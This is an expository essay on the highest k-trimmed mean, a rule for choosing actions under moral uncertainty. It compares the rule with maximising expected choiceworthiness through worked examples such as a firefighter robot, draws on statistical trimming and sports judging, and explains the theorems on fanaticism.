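# The highest k-trimmed mean: a rule for acting on several moral theories without letting extreme ones decide

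## Several moral theories, one decision, and how an extreme theory takes over

The highest k-trimmed mean is a rule for choosing between actions under moral uncertainty. A person is morally uncertain when she knows the relevant facts but not what she ought to do, because she does not know which moral view is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do in either case, but she has no settled opinion about how much she owes to distant strangers. The members of a government face the same difficulty over a carbon tax if they know what the tax would do to the economy and the climate, but not how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people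 now alive.

Alice and the government have to act, probably before either settles the moral question. A theory of how to act on several moral views at once could therefore help them.

### Theories, credences and expected choiceworthiness

The model has a set A of available actions and a set T of moral theories. Each theory t is a function that assigns a real number t(a) to every action a. Philosophers call this number the action's choiceworthiness according to t. The higher it is, the stronger the reason to do the action if t is correct. A function c gives each theory a credence c(t), a weight between 0 and 1, and the credences sum to 1.

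The calculation ignores everything else about a theory, which suits some theories better than others. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, doubts that Kant's ethics provides more than a ranking. In this ranking, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask whether the first gap is wider than the second. The rules discussed below all need numbers and take them as given.

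Credence can mean one person's confidence in a theory, as when Alice thinks it 70% likely that she owes the money to the children, or the share of a society that supports the theory. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, the paper that introduced the weighted trimmed mean, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) work mainly with shares of support because they have in mind machines that act on behalf of a public that disagrees about ethics. They add that their results also apply to a single person, and Szabo and Modgil (2026) allow both readings in *Accounting for Context*. The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but the objection to a bad rule differs, because a person who neglects a view she is nearly certain of reasons badly, while a machine that neglects the view of nearly everyone it serves has a legitimacy problem.

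The most influential way of combining the numbers is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, MEC for short. For each action, multiply every theory's evaluation by the credence in that theory and add up the products:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a), summed over all theories t in T.

The decision-maker then chooses the action with the highest total. Because the credences sum to 1, the total is a weighted average of the evaluations. This is the ordinary formula for expected utility, with credences in theories in place of the probabilities of outcomes.

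MacAskill uses an example to show why one might average across theories instead of following the one that seems most likely. A doctor has one vial of a drug, one human patient and two sick chimpanzees, and thinks it as likely as not that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's. If she splits the drug, the human recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees partly. Splitting scores 99 if chimpanzees do not count and 199 if they do, so its expected choiceworthiness is 149. Giving everything to the chimpanzees scores 0 or 200, an expected 100, and giving everything to the human does no better. Splitting is one point worse than the best option on either view, so a doctor who followed only one theory would never do it. Yet it seems the sensible choice, because each alternative risks a grave wrong to gain one point.

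Following the most likely theory also makes the decision depend on how one counts theories. Suppose someone gives 60% of her credence to hedonistic utilitarianism and 40% to a rival, and then learns that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions. If she gives each version 30%, the rival becomes the most likely theory and she follows it instead, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. MEC avoids this problem. If the two versions evaluate the actions alike, their products add up to what the single theory contributed before.

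MacAskill also argues, more generally, that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way as uncertainty about facts. Someone may be unsure whether chickens are persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience (a factual question) or which experiences make something a person (a moral question). It would be odd if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

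MEC therefore takes into account both credence and stakes, meaning how far apart a theory's evaluations of the available actions are. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of a person who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. She has one third of her credence in Kantian ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism. Kantian ethics gives the truth 10 and the lie −100; utilitarianism gives the truth 1 and the lie 2. Telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying one of −32, so she should tell the truth, even though she thinks it twice as likely as not that lying is right. Few people will object to this result, because the choice matters far more under Kantian ethics than under utilitarianism. But MEC also allows a theory with a credence of a hundredth, or a millionth, to outweigh the others if its stakes are high enough.

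### The firefighter robot

Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with FROBO, a small mobile robot that assists a fire brigade. The robot has climbed through rubble into a smoke-filled hallway of a burning residential building, and the firefighters need about five minutes to clear the rubble and follow. On the right, an open door leads to a burning room where a person has collapsed. The room will burn out before the firefighters arrive unless the robot holds back the flames with its extinguisher. On the left is a closed door, which the robot could break down just in time for the firefighters' arrival. Four people are listed as living behind it, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are still inside. It only has time for one room.

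Under the robot's version of utilitarianism, the left room is better because the expected number of lives there is two, compared with one in the right room. The robot's version of deontology, an ethics of duties, includes an absolute obligation to save a person in immediate danger of dying. Under this theory the right room is better, because the person there is certainly in such danger, whereas the left room may be empty. Both theories evaluate both actions negatively, because someone may die whatever the robot does. Nearly all the people for whom the robot acts favour utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99.

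| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The last column is the MEC formula at work:

- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The right room scores 89.01 higher, so the robot goes right. The theory with 1% of the credence determines the decision, even though the theory with 99% favors the other room.

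Utilitarianism favours the left room by 1 point, and deontology favours the right room by 9,000. Weighted by their credences of 99% and 1%, these gaps become 0.99 and 90, so the right room wins. If deontology's credence is c, the right room wins whenever 9,000c exceeds 1 − c, which happens when c is above 1/9,001, or about 0.011%. In a city of a million people, 112 deontologists would be enough to direct the robot against the wishes of the other 999,888. More generally, if one theory's gap is G times as large as the opposing gap, that theory prevails once its credence exceeds 1/(1 + G), which approaches zero as G grows.

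Philosophers use the word fanaticism for cases like this, in which a theory with low credence determines the decision, usually because it posits extreme stakes. Szabo and colleagues also define the word precisely, and their theorems rest on that definition. Many people would defend sending the robot to the collapsed person. The objection is to how MEC reaches that choice, since it would have given the same answer if the 1% theory had been a repellent doctrine with the same two numbers.

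In response to the worry that the problem comes from scoring deontology unfairly, Szabo and colleagues argue that real moral views do differ this much in what they take to be at stake. International law forbids torture even if it were the only way to avert a catastrophe. Utilitarian views can be just as extreme, for instance when they count the enormous number of people who may live in the far future. These examples show that some theories involve huge stakes, but not that −10,000 is the right figure for this one, and the paper takes no position on how to arrive at such figures. However, MEC's weakness does not depend on the particular figure, as the threshold shows.

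### Where the worry comes from

MacAskill and colleagues credit the problem of fanaticism to the philosopher Jacob Ross, who discussed it in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) while arguing against nihilism and relativism. MacAskill raised it in his thesis as an objection to MEC, and the later book discusses it in its sixth chapter with much the same example.

Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives the lie a choiceworthiness of +9.99 and honesty 0. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences, which is naturally represented by giving the lie a choiceworthiness of −∞. The lie's expected choiceworthiness is then −∞ for any nonzero credence in absolutism, however small. Under MEC, he should therefore let ten people die. This seems absurd to MacAskill and colleagues,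 since Doug is almost certain both that he should lie and that it is extremely important that he does.

Infinite evaluations cause a further problem, which MacAskill and colleagues say "simply breaks MEC". A realistic Doug should also have some small credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so honesty scores −∞ too. Most options will be infinitely good according to one theory he has some credence in and infinitely bad according to another. The sum of +∞ and −∞ is undefined, so MEC can no longer rank anything.

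Baker is right to separate this paralysis from the takeover by large finite numbers, because solving one problem need not solve the other. Some number systems allow infinite quantities to be added and subtracted without breakdown. MEC would give an answer again if it used one of these systems, but any credence in an infinite theory, unless it is itself infinitely small, would still outweigh every finite consideration.

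Fanaticism can arise even when every value is finite. MacAskill supposes a one in ten thousand chance that an insect has a millionth of the moral value of a human being. With 10¹⁹ insects in the world, their expected moral value equals that of a billion humans. For bacteria he supposes a one in a billion chance of a billionth of the value of a human. There are about 10³¹ bacteria, so their expected value equals that of ten trillion humans. On these figures, the early death of bacteria might be the most important moral problem. MacAskill calls such conclusions ridiculous, but he does not think one can avoid them by setting the credences to zero.

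Ross had considered this reply, that a reasonable person has no credence, or only an infinitely small one, in such a fanatical theory. Ross had also considered accepting MEC's conclusion, however counterintuitive. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. Having zero credence in absolutism means being certain that no evidence could ever count in its favour, and such certainty would be remarkable given that Kant, on some readings, was an absolutist. Nor can one accept MEC's conclusion in cases where MEC yields none. They still keep MEC, mainly because tiny probabilities of vast outcomes cause the same trouble in decisions under purely factual uncertainty, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. Baker doubts this. Szabo and colleagues take the problem as a reason to replace MEC. They call a theory that overrides all others, whatever their support, a dictator, and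 they argue that a society is unlikely to accept machines that may ignore the views most of its members hold. Their framework allows only real numbers as evaluations, which rules out the breakdown at infinity, and they set out to prevent the takeover that can still happen with finite values.

### Comparing differences and comparing levels

Saying that deontology's gap is 9,000 times as large as utilitarianism's assumes that the two theories can be compared, and it is not obvious that they can. Killing one person to save fifty is wrong under a theory of rights, while refusing to do so is wrong under utilitarianism, and MacAskill sees no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake. MEC requires an answer because it depends on how much more strongly one theory favours an action over its alternative than another theory does.

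A comparison of levels tells us whether one theory's number for an action is higher or lower than another theory's number for the same action. In the robot's case, deontology gives the left room −10,000 and utilitarianism gives it −1, so deontology's evaluation is lower. MEC, at least in the version that MacAskill defends, does not depend on this comparison. If we add 10,000 to both of deontology's evaluations, the left room gets 0 and the right room gets 9,000. Expected choiceworthiness becomes −0.99 for the left room and 88.02 for the right, so the right room still wins by 89.01. The ranking stays the same because the shift raises every action's total by the same amount.

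The shift changes the order of the evaluations, moving deontology's number for the left room from the lowest on the list to the highest. Discarding the lowest and highest evaluations of each action therefore requires comparisons of levels across theories. Szabo and colleagues assume that differences, levels and the position of zero can all be meaningfully compared, so the only rescaling they allow is to multiply all theories' evaluations by the same positive number. They describe this as an assumption that MEC already makes, but MacAskill's account of MEC assumes less. The trimmed mean therefore rests on a stronger premise than the rule it is meant to replace. That premise may be true. MacAskill and colleagues themselves defend a single scale of choiceworthiness that many theories share, which would presumably supply levels as well as differences. Still, someone who accepts only comparisons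 of differences can apply MEC but not the trimmed mean.

Jazon Szabo, Natalia Criado, Jose Such and Sanjay Modgil, computer scientists at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València, proposed the highest k-trimmed mean. They posted their paper online in December 2023 and published it in March 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024). For each action, the rule sets aside the lowest and highest evaluations, up to a share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. It then ranks the actions by these averages.

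## How the k-trimmed mean is calculated

The calculation uses the same credences and evaluations as MEC, plus the cut-off k, which must be at least 0 and below 0.5 and which the decision-maker has to choose beforehand. For a single action, the definition that Szabo and colleagues give comes to four steps:

1. Sort the theories by the number they give the action, from lowest to highest. (If two theories give the same number, some convention has to settle their order.)
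2. Go up the list from the bottom and remove theories as long as their total credence is at most k. Stop at the first theory that would take the total above k, and leave that theory whole.
3. Go down the list from the top and do the same, with a separate allowance of k.
4. Multiply the evaluation of each remaining theory by its credence and add up the products.

The sum is the action's score. The decision-maker repeats the steps for every other action and ranks the actions by score. The decision-maker sorts the numbers separately for each action because a theory that gives one action the lowest number may give another a middling number or the highest. A theory can therefore count towards one action's score but not another's, which causes trouble when all the theories rank the same action highest.

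The procedure never empties the list, because it removes at most k of the credence from each end, or 2k in total, and 2k is less than 1.

With k = 0.1, the firefighter robot in the burning building changes its decision and goes left. Deontology rates both rooms lower than utilitarianism does, and its credence of 0.01 is within the allowance, so the rule removes it from the bottom of both lists. Utilitarianism's credence of 0.99 is too large to remove from either end, so only utilitarianism is left for both rooms. Any k of at least 0.01 has this effect.

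### An example with five theories

The robot's case has only two theories, so after the rule removes one, there is nothing left to average. Suppose instead that a person divides her credence among five theories and must choose between actions a and b.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.05 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0.15 | −5 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| Theory 4 | 0.30 | 6 | 3 |
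| Theory 5 | 0.10 | 50 | 4 |

Action a is best according to theories 3, 4 and 5, which together have 80% of the credence, but b wins under MEC. Theory 1 contributes 0.05 × (−1,000) = −50 to the total for a, and the other four theories contribute 7.65, so a's total is −42.35, compared with 2.25 for b.

Now set k at 0.1. At the bottom of the list for a, theory 1 has a credence of 0.05 and goes. Removing theory 2 as well would take the total to 0.20, so theory 2 stays. At the top, theory 5 uses up the allowance exactly and goes, and theory 4 stays. The five theories happen to fall in the same order for b, so the same three remain for both actions:

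- action a: 0.15 × (−5) + 0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.65
- action b: 0.15 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.85

Action a now wins. If theory 1 had given it −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, its expected choiceworthiness would have dropped to −49,992.35, but its trimmed score would still be 2.65.

The rule drops evaluations based on their position in the ordered list, regardless of how far they are from the others. The evaluations of b run evenly from 0 to 4, so none is extreme, but the rule still drops the 0 and the 4. It also drops the 50 that theory 5 gives to a, the winning action, even though the 50 counts in a's favor.

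A third action, c, shows why the theories must be sorted separately for each action. Suppose theories 1 to 5 give it 3, 8, 2, −4 and 5. Theory 4 is now at the bottom, with a credence of 0.30, and theory 2 is at the top, with 0.15. Both credences exceed the allowance, so the rule removes nothing, and c scores 1.45, the same as under MEC.

### The missing division

The score of c is a sum over all of the credence, while the scores of a and b are sums over 0.85 of it. The formula that Szabo and colleagues print does not correct for this difference. Turning the sums into averages would require rescaling, which means dividing each sum by the credence that is left after trimming. In the five-theory example, rescaling turns 2.65 and 1.85 into 2.65/0.85 = 3.12 and 1.85/0.85 = 2.18, and it leaves c at 1.45.

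Szabo and colleagues seem to have meant to include the division. By their formula, the left room in the robot's case scores 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, but their worked example gives it −1, which is −0.99 divided by 0.99. The robot's choice is the same either way, because the surviving credence is 0.99 for both rooms, so the division changes both scores in the same proportion.

Leaving out the rescaling matters when the surviving credence differs between actions. Suppose every surviving theory gives two actions exactly 10. If the rule has removed 15% of the credence for the first action and none for the second, their unrescaled scores are 8.5 and 10, and the second wins for no moral reason. If every surviving theory gives both actions −10 instead, the scores are −8.5 and −10, and the first wins. Removing credence without rescaling pulls scores towards zero, which lowers positive scores and raises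 negative ones, so the ranking can depend on where the zero of the scale lies. With rescaling, adding the same amount to every evaluation raises every score by that amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In their later paper, Szabo and Modgil do rescale the weights to add up to 1, and there the weights also vary by action. The robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, and it can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. Whether the insulin will save many lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot in a hurry predicts badly, so Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for the left room only. That leaves 0.06 and 0.4, and dividing both by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room the credences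 remain 0.6 and 0.4. Weights would be rescaled in the same way after trimming, but trimming differs in principle because it cancels a theory's credence entirely for a given action. Szabo and Modgil do not allow a multiplier of zero, because they do not want the circumstances to do this.

### Exact trimming

The published method removes a theory entirely or not at all, and "whole-theory trimming" is a convenient name for it. One can also cut into a theory. Picture the theories side by side on a line of length 1, sorted by their evaluations of an action, so that each takes up a stretch as long as its credence. Exact trimming cuts the line at k and at 1 − k, discards the two ends and averages what lies between. If q(p) is the evaluation at position p on the line, the score is

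score(a) = 1/(1 − 2k) × ∫ q(p) dp, from p = k to p = 1 − k.

The integral is a sum in which each theory contributes its evaluation times the length of the part of its stretch that falls between the two cuts.

In the five-theory example, theory 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.05 and theory 2 the stretch from 0.05 to 0.20. The cut at 0.1 removes all of theory 1 and a third of theory 2, which keeps 0.10 of its 0.15. At the other end, the cut at 0.9 falls exactly on the boundary between theories 4 and 5. The scores are

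- action a: (0.10 × (−5) + 0.40 × 4 + 0.30 × 6) / 0.8 = 3.63
- action b: (0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 3) / 0.8 = 2.25

Exact trimming removes a tenth of the credence from each end for every action, including action c, which whole-theory trimming left unchanged. Action c then scores 1.31. Because exact trimming always keeps 1 − 2k of the credence, dividing by 1 − 2k changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the actions.

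| | Action a | Action b | Choice between a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | −42.35 | 2.25 | b |
| Whole-theory trimming, unrescaled | 2.65 | 1.85 | a |
| Whole-theory trimming, rescaled | 3.12 | 2.18 | a |
| Exact trimming | 3.63 | 2.25 | a |

All the trimmed scores in the table favour a, and every version of the trimmed mean also sends the robot left. Exact trimming gives the two rooms scores of −1 and −2, because utilitarianism occupies the whole stretch of the line from 0.1 to 0.9. With other numbers the versions can disagree, so a claim about "the" trimmed mean may be true of only some of them.

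### From the mean to the median

If k is 0, the rule cannot remove any credence. Szabo and Modgil define credences as strictly greater than zero, so removing any theory would remove some credence. All five theories therefore stay in the sum, the remaining credence is 1, and every version of the rule is the same as MEC.

The highest median, the second rule that Szabo and colleagues propose as an alternative to MEC, is at the other extreme. It ranks actions by their credence-weighted median evaluation. To find an action's median, we sort the theories as before and add up their credences from the bottom until the total reaches at least one half. The median is the evaluation given by the theory where this happens. In the five-theory example, the running total goes 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, so the median is theory 3's evaluation, which is 4 for a and 2 for b, and a wins.

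Trimming never removes this middle theory. The theories below it have less than half of the credence, and adding the middle theory's credence brings the total to at least one half, which is more than k. Counting from the top gives the same result. As k rises, the rule removes the theories on either side, and from k = 0.4 only theory 3 is left in the example. Each option's rescaled score is then theory 3's evaluation of it, 4 for a and 2 for b. With a cut-off close enough to 0.5, rescaled and exact trimming both reproduce the highest median, except where the theories divide at exactly one half and there is no single middle theory.

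The unrescaled sum does not behave this way. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. They assign action x the values 0, 10 and 20, and action y the values 8, 0 and 20. Action x has the higher median, 10 compared with 8. At k = 0.45, only one theory survives for each action. The survivor for x has a credence of 0.25, so the unrescaled score is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The survivor for y has a credence of 0.40, so the score is 0.40 × 8 = 3.2. Action y wins only because its middle theory has a higher credence. This is probably the clearest reason to treat the missing division as a slip and not as part of the proposal.

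### Trimmed means in statistics

Statisticians used trimmed means long before anyone applied them to moral theories. Suppose ten people read the same scale. Nine write down 70 kilograms, and the tenth writes 700 by mistake. The mean is 133. If we drop the lowest and highest readings and average the other eight, we get 70.

*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) gives the standard definition. The k-trimmed mean of a sample of n numbers is the sum of those left after removing the k smallest and the k largest, divided by n − 2k. Here k is a count of data points, not a share of them. If n theories all have the same credence, the moral rule gives exactly this statistic, but only if its sum is rescaled. Setting k at zero gives the ordinary mean, and the largest possible k gives a median. The statistician John Tukey recommended the method in 1962 for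 data that contain outliers. When Stigler compared estimators on real data sets in 1977, the mean that trimmed a tenth of the data at each end was often among the best. A later analysis did not quite support this result but still found that trimmed means did well.

The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* measures resistance to bad data by the breakdown point, the largest fraction of a sample that can be replaced with arbitrary numbers while the estimate stays within some bound. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because changing a single number can move it by any amount. The median's is about one half. A trimmed mean's is roughly the share removed at each end, so a mean that drops 10% at each end can tolerate about 10% of arbitrary values.

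The same reasoning applies to theories with unequal credences. Suppose theories with a total credence of at most k give an action arbitrary numbers. The rule removes any of these numbers that fall below all the other theories' numbers, because the theories behind them have a total credence of at most k. It removes any that rise above all the others for the same reason. The remaining numbers, and therefore their average, lie between the lowest and highest evaluations that the other theories give. The trimmed mean thus prevents a tiny credence from taking over a decision, because the extreme theories can still shift an action's score but cannot move it outside the range of the rest.

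The guarantee depends on choosing k well. Oliveira and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean does about as well as any estimator can when an adversary may corrupt a fixed share of the data in any way. Their result requires trimming slightly more than that share at each end, and they consider it a drawback that one must know the share in advance. *Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means* (2024) mentions that mislabeling of laboratory samples is well documented, and a biologist might estimate the share from how often a laboratory makes this mistake. It is much less clear how a morally uncertain person would estimate the corresponding share.

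### Is an extreme evaluation an outlier?

We suspect that the person who wrote 700 kilograms made a mistake, because all ten readings were attempts to measure the same thing, and one that lies far from the others is more likely to be an error than a discovery. *Robust estimators* also attributes outliers to exceptional circumstances and to changes in whatever produces the data. But it is reasonable to set outliers aside without looking into each one, because we suspect that they are misleading.

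An extreme moral evaluation is not necessarily a mistake. Szabo and Modgil suppose that a theory that absolutely bans torture may assign torture a negative number ten times as large as a consequentialist theory does. A small number would misrepresent the ban.

To someone unsure which moral theory is true, the theories are rival hypotheses, at most one of which is right, rather than repeated measurements of one quantity. A theory's extreme verdicts may make it less believable, as many people would say of a theory that forbids a harmless lie that would save ten lives. That is a reason to give the theory a lower credence. Once she has set her credence with such verdicts in mind, removing the theory as well would count its implausibility twice.

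Statisticians and morally uncertain people also use averages for different purposes. A statistician uses a sample to estimate something about a population. Trimming the sample can make her estimate more accurate if the data are bad, and makes it only slightly less precise if they are good. According to *Robust estimators*, dropping a tenth of the data at each end raises the variance of the estimate by about 6% when the data follow a normal distribution. The morally uncertain person has no sampling error to reduce, because her list of theories and credences is complete and she can calculate the full average exactly. For her, the trimmed mean is a different quantity from the expected choiceworthiness, not a better estimate of it, so she needs a moral or practical reason to prefer it.

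One possible reason is that the numbers are uncertain even if the theories are not. Somebody has to turn "torture is absolutely forbidden" into a figure on the same scale as a count of lives. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and under MEC that mistake can determine which option is chosen. This makes the moral case more like the misread scale. But trimming removes low-credence theories at the ends of the list whether or not anyone has made a mistake about them, and it doesn't help if the mistake concerns a theory with more credence than k.

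### Exaggerated reports

The analogy works better when credences represent shares of a society. Machines that act for the public would presumably ask the members of each group how much is at stake for them, and people who know their answers will be averaged have a motive to exaggerate. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes the statistician Francis Galton, who made the point in 1907 that averaging "assigns voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". An extreme number obtained this way is suspect, much like a reading of 700 kilograms, even if the view behind it is sincere.

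Institutions already trim for this reason. Figure skating drops the highest and lowest marks, and LIBOR, for years the main benchmark for lending between banks, left out the top and bottom quarters of the rates banks submitted. In *Combining expert judgment*, Hurley and Lior (2002) studied trimming for panels in which each member ranks the options and some members vote strategically. In their computer simulation, trimmed means compared favourably with other procedures. However, the simulation covered only a single decision, and the panel members had equal weight and submitted rankings rather than stakes.

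Halfpipe judging in freestyle skiing is a real-world example of trimming. Judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five judges' scores. The international ski federation then moved to six judges, occasionally seven, and began to drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging. One run under the new system received 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. Dropping one of the 60s and the 42 gives an average of 56.75, compared with a plain mean of 54.83.

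Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, used this change to study whether trimming alters how judges score. They analysed 29,383 scores from World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2013 and 2024. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges on the panel did in men's events, and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards they gave 0.10 points less in men's events and 0.21 more in women's. With controls for the run and the judge, the favouritism was significant before the change and insignificant in most comparisons after it. At about the same time, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between scores, which might explain some of the improvement. However, if the alert were responsible, one would expect the scores for a given run to move closer together, and they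 did not.

Louis and colleagues reach a less encouraging conclusion from theory. In their model, each member of a group reports a number, the outcome is the trimmed mean of the reports, and each member wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their ideal. They prove that with any amount of trimming short of the median, everyone in equilibrium, with at most one exception, reports the lowest or highest number allowed. They illustrate the general problem with an office that has to agree on a temperature. Suppose the thermostat runs from 16 to 26 degrees, two of five colleagues would like 17 and 18, and the other three would like 25. By their theorem, the first two ask for 16 and the others for 26. The plain mean is 22 degrees. Dropping one report at each end gives 22.7, but the colleagues still exaggerate just as much. Under the median, they can safely report their ideals, and the thermostat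 is then set to 25.

A laboratory experiment with groups of five mostly supported this. Participants misreported their preferences whether or not the highest and lowest reports were trimmed, although those with extreme preferences reported somewhat more truthfully as trimming increased. People were more sincere under the median. The journal version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), also finds that people keep polarising at all but the most extreme levels of trimming.

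This is because a discarded report still affects the average. As Krumer and colleagues point out, when a judge gives a favourite the top score, that score is deleted, but the next-highest score, which would otherwise have been deleted, is kept. Similarly, if the supporters of theory 1 changed their evaluation of action a from −1,000 to +1,000, exact trimming would still discard it. But removing it from the top would use up half of the allowance there, so half of theory 5's weight, with its evaluation of 50, would stay in the average. More of theory 2's weight would be removed from the bottom, and the score of a would rise from 3.63 to 7.06. Under exact trimming, overstating the case for an action can never lower its score.

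Krumer and colleagues suggest that the ski judges became fairer because they care about their reputation. The published results mark the deleted scores, and a judge whose scores are often deleted looks biased. This explanation seems plausible, though their data are not enough to confirm it or rule it out. People who answer an anonymous survey about ethics have no such reputation to protect, and are probably more like the laboratory participants than the judges. Trimming would limit how much their exaggerations could change the result, but it would give them little reason to stop exaggerating.

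Even this limited protection has no obvious counterpart for a single person, because she is not trying to manipulate herself. She may still be mistaken when she writes down −1,000 for a theory she half understands.

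## What the theorems on fanaticism prove and what they leave open

With k = 0.1, the trimmed mean sends the firefighter robot to the left room, as nearly everyone it serves would want, but one good result does not show that the rule avoids fanaticism in general. Philosophers had discussed fanaticism through examples without defining it mathematically, so Szabo and colleagues wrote a definition. They proved that MEC is fanatical at every level of credence and that the trimmed mean is not fanatical up to its cut-off. Both results are correct, but the second is much weaker than it sounds.

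### The definitions

A framework is a set of theories T together with their credences c. A rule f takes a framework and returns a ranking of the available actions, possibly with ties. MEC, the trimmed mean and the highest median are all rules.

A group of theories D within T is a dominant subset if its own ranking is also the overall ranking, although the remaining theories would rank the actions differently:

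f(D) = f(T) and f(T \ D) ≠ f(T).

T \ D is the set of theories in T that are not in D. To apply the rule to part of a framework, we scale up the credences in that part until they sum to 1. In the robot's case, deontology is a dominant subset under MEC. Deontology alone ranks the right room first, as does MEC applied to both theories, but utilitarianism alone ranks the left room first.

An extended framework is an existing framework with a group of theories E added. If the added theories have total credence s, the credence of each old theory t shrinks in proportion, to c′(t) = (1 − s) · c(t). In a society, this happens when newcomers arrive with their own moral views and nobody else changes their mind. In a single person, it happens when she begins to take seriously some theories she had not considered before.

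A rule is k-fanatical if, for every framework and every set of at least two actions, there is some group of added theories E, with a total credence of at most k, that becomes a dominant subset:

for every T, c and A there is an E with c′(E) ≤ k and f(E) = f(T ∪ E) ≠ f(T).

We can picture this as a contest between a defender and a fanatic. The defender picks any framework and any actions. The fanatic then invents theories with a credence of k or less and gives them evaluations of any size. The rule is k-fanatical if the fanatic can take over the ranking whatever the defender picks.

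Finally, a rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing in God.

A rule that is fanatical at one level is also fanatical at every higher level, because a group with at most 1% of the credence also has at most 10%. So each rule has a threshold, and the theorems determine where it is.

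| Rule | Levels at which it is fanatical |
|---|---|
| MEC | every level above 0 |
| Maximin (rank actions by their worst evaluation) | every level above 0 |
| Highest k-trimmed mean | every level above k, none up to k |
| Highest median | none below one half |

The last row stops at one half because a group with more than half the credence is a majority, and few people would call it fanatical for a majority to prevail.

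### Why MEC and maximin are Pascalian

The proof for MEC constructs a theory whose evaluations are large enough to offset its small credence. Suppose the fanatic may give her theory a credence of only ε. She picks a number g(a) for each action a and sets the theory's evaluation of a to g(a)/ε. MEC multiplies this by ε, so the theory adds exactly g(a) to the action's total, however small ε is.

She still has to choose g so that it outweighs everything else. If EC(a) is the action's expected choiceworthiness in the original framework, she can set g(a) = −5 · EC(a). The new total is

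(1 − ε) · EC(a) − 5 · EC(a) = −(4 + ε) · EC(a).

This ranks the actions in the opposite order to the original framework and in the same order as the added theory, which is therefore dominant. (If the original framework rates all the actions equally, any g that tells them apart will do.)

Suppose the robot starts with utilitarianism alone, which gives the left room −1 and the right room −2. The fanatic adds a theory with a credence of 0.001. Her values of g are 5 and 10, so her theory gives the left room 5,000 and the right room 10,000:

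- left room: 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.001
- right room: 0.999 × (−2) + 0.001 × 10,000 = 8.002

The robot now goes right. With a credence of one in a million, evaluations of 5 million and 10 million would have the same effect.

The theorem implies that, however small a positive credence is, some possible theory held at that credence would determine what MEC recommends. It does not imply that every theory with a tiny credence would do so, or that any theory people actually hold would. The theory's evaluations have to be chosen to fit its credence. If they are fixed, the theory no longer determines the recommendation once its credence is low enough, as happens to deontology in the robot's original case below about 0.011%. The construction also needs evaluations of unlimited size, so it would fail if all theories had to use a scale from 0 to 100.

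Maximin is even more exposed. It ranks actions only by their worst evaluations, so the fanatic can control the choice by giving every action a lower number than any other theory does, in whatever order she likes. If she adds a theory that gives the left room −20 and the right room −10, those become the worst evaluations, and the robot goes right. Because maximin ignores credence, the same theory, with the same modest numbers, determines the choice whether its credence is 10% or one in a billion. Under MEC, the fanatic would have to raise the stakes each time the credence fell. Both rules are still Pascalian, because the definition lets the fanatic choose her theory after she knows how much credence it will have.

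### Why trimming moves the threshold to k

Suppose k is 0.1 and the fanatic's theory has a credence of 0.11. Whole-theory trimming never removes a theory with credence above k, because that would exceed the allowance, so her theory counts in full for every action. The other theories can add only a limited amount to an action's score, which depends on their largest evaluations, so she can outweigh them by spacing her own evaluations widely enough. Dividing by the surviving credence does not stop her, because the divisor always lies between 1 − 2k and 1. Exact trimming removes most of her theory's credence but leaves at least 0.01, and she can make up for the loss by using larger numbers. Under either method, the trimmed mean is fanatical at every level above k. Under whole-theory trimming, a theory's possible influence also jumps as soon as its credence passes k.

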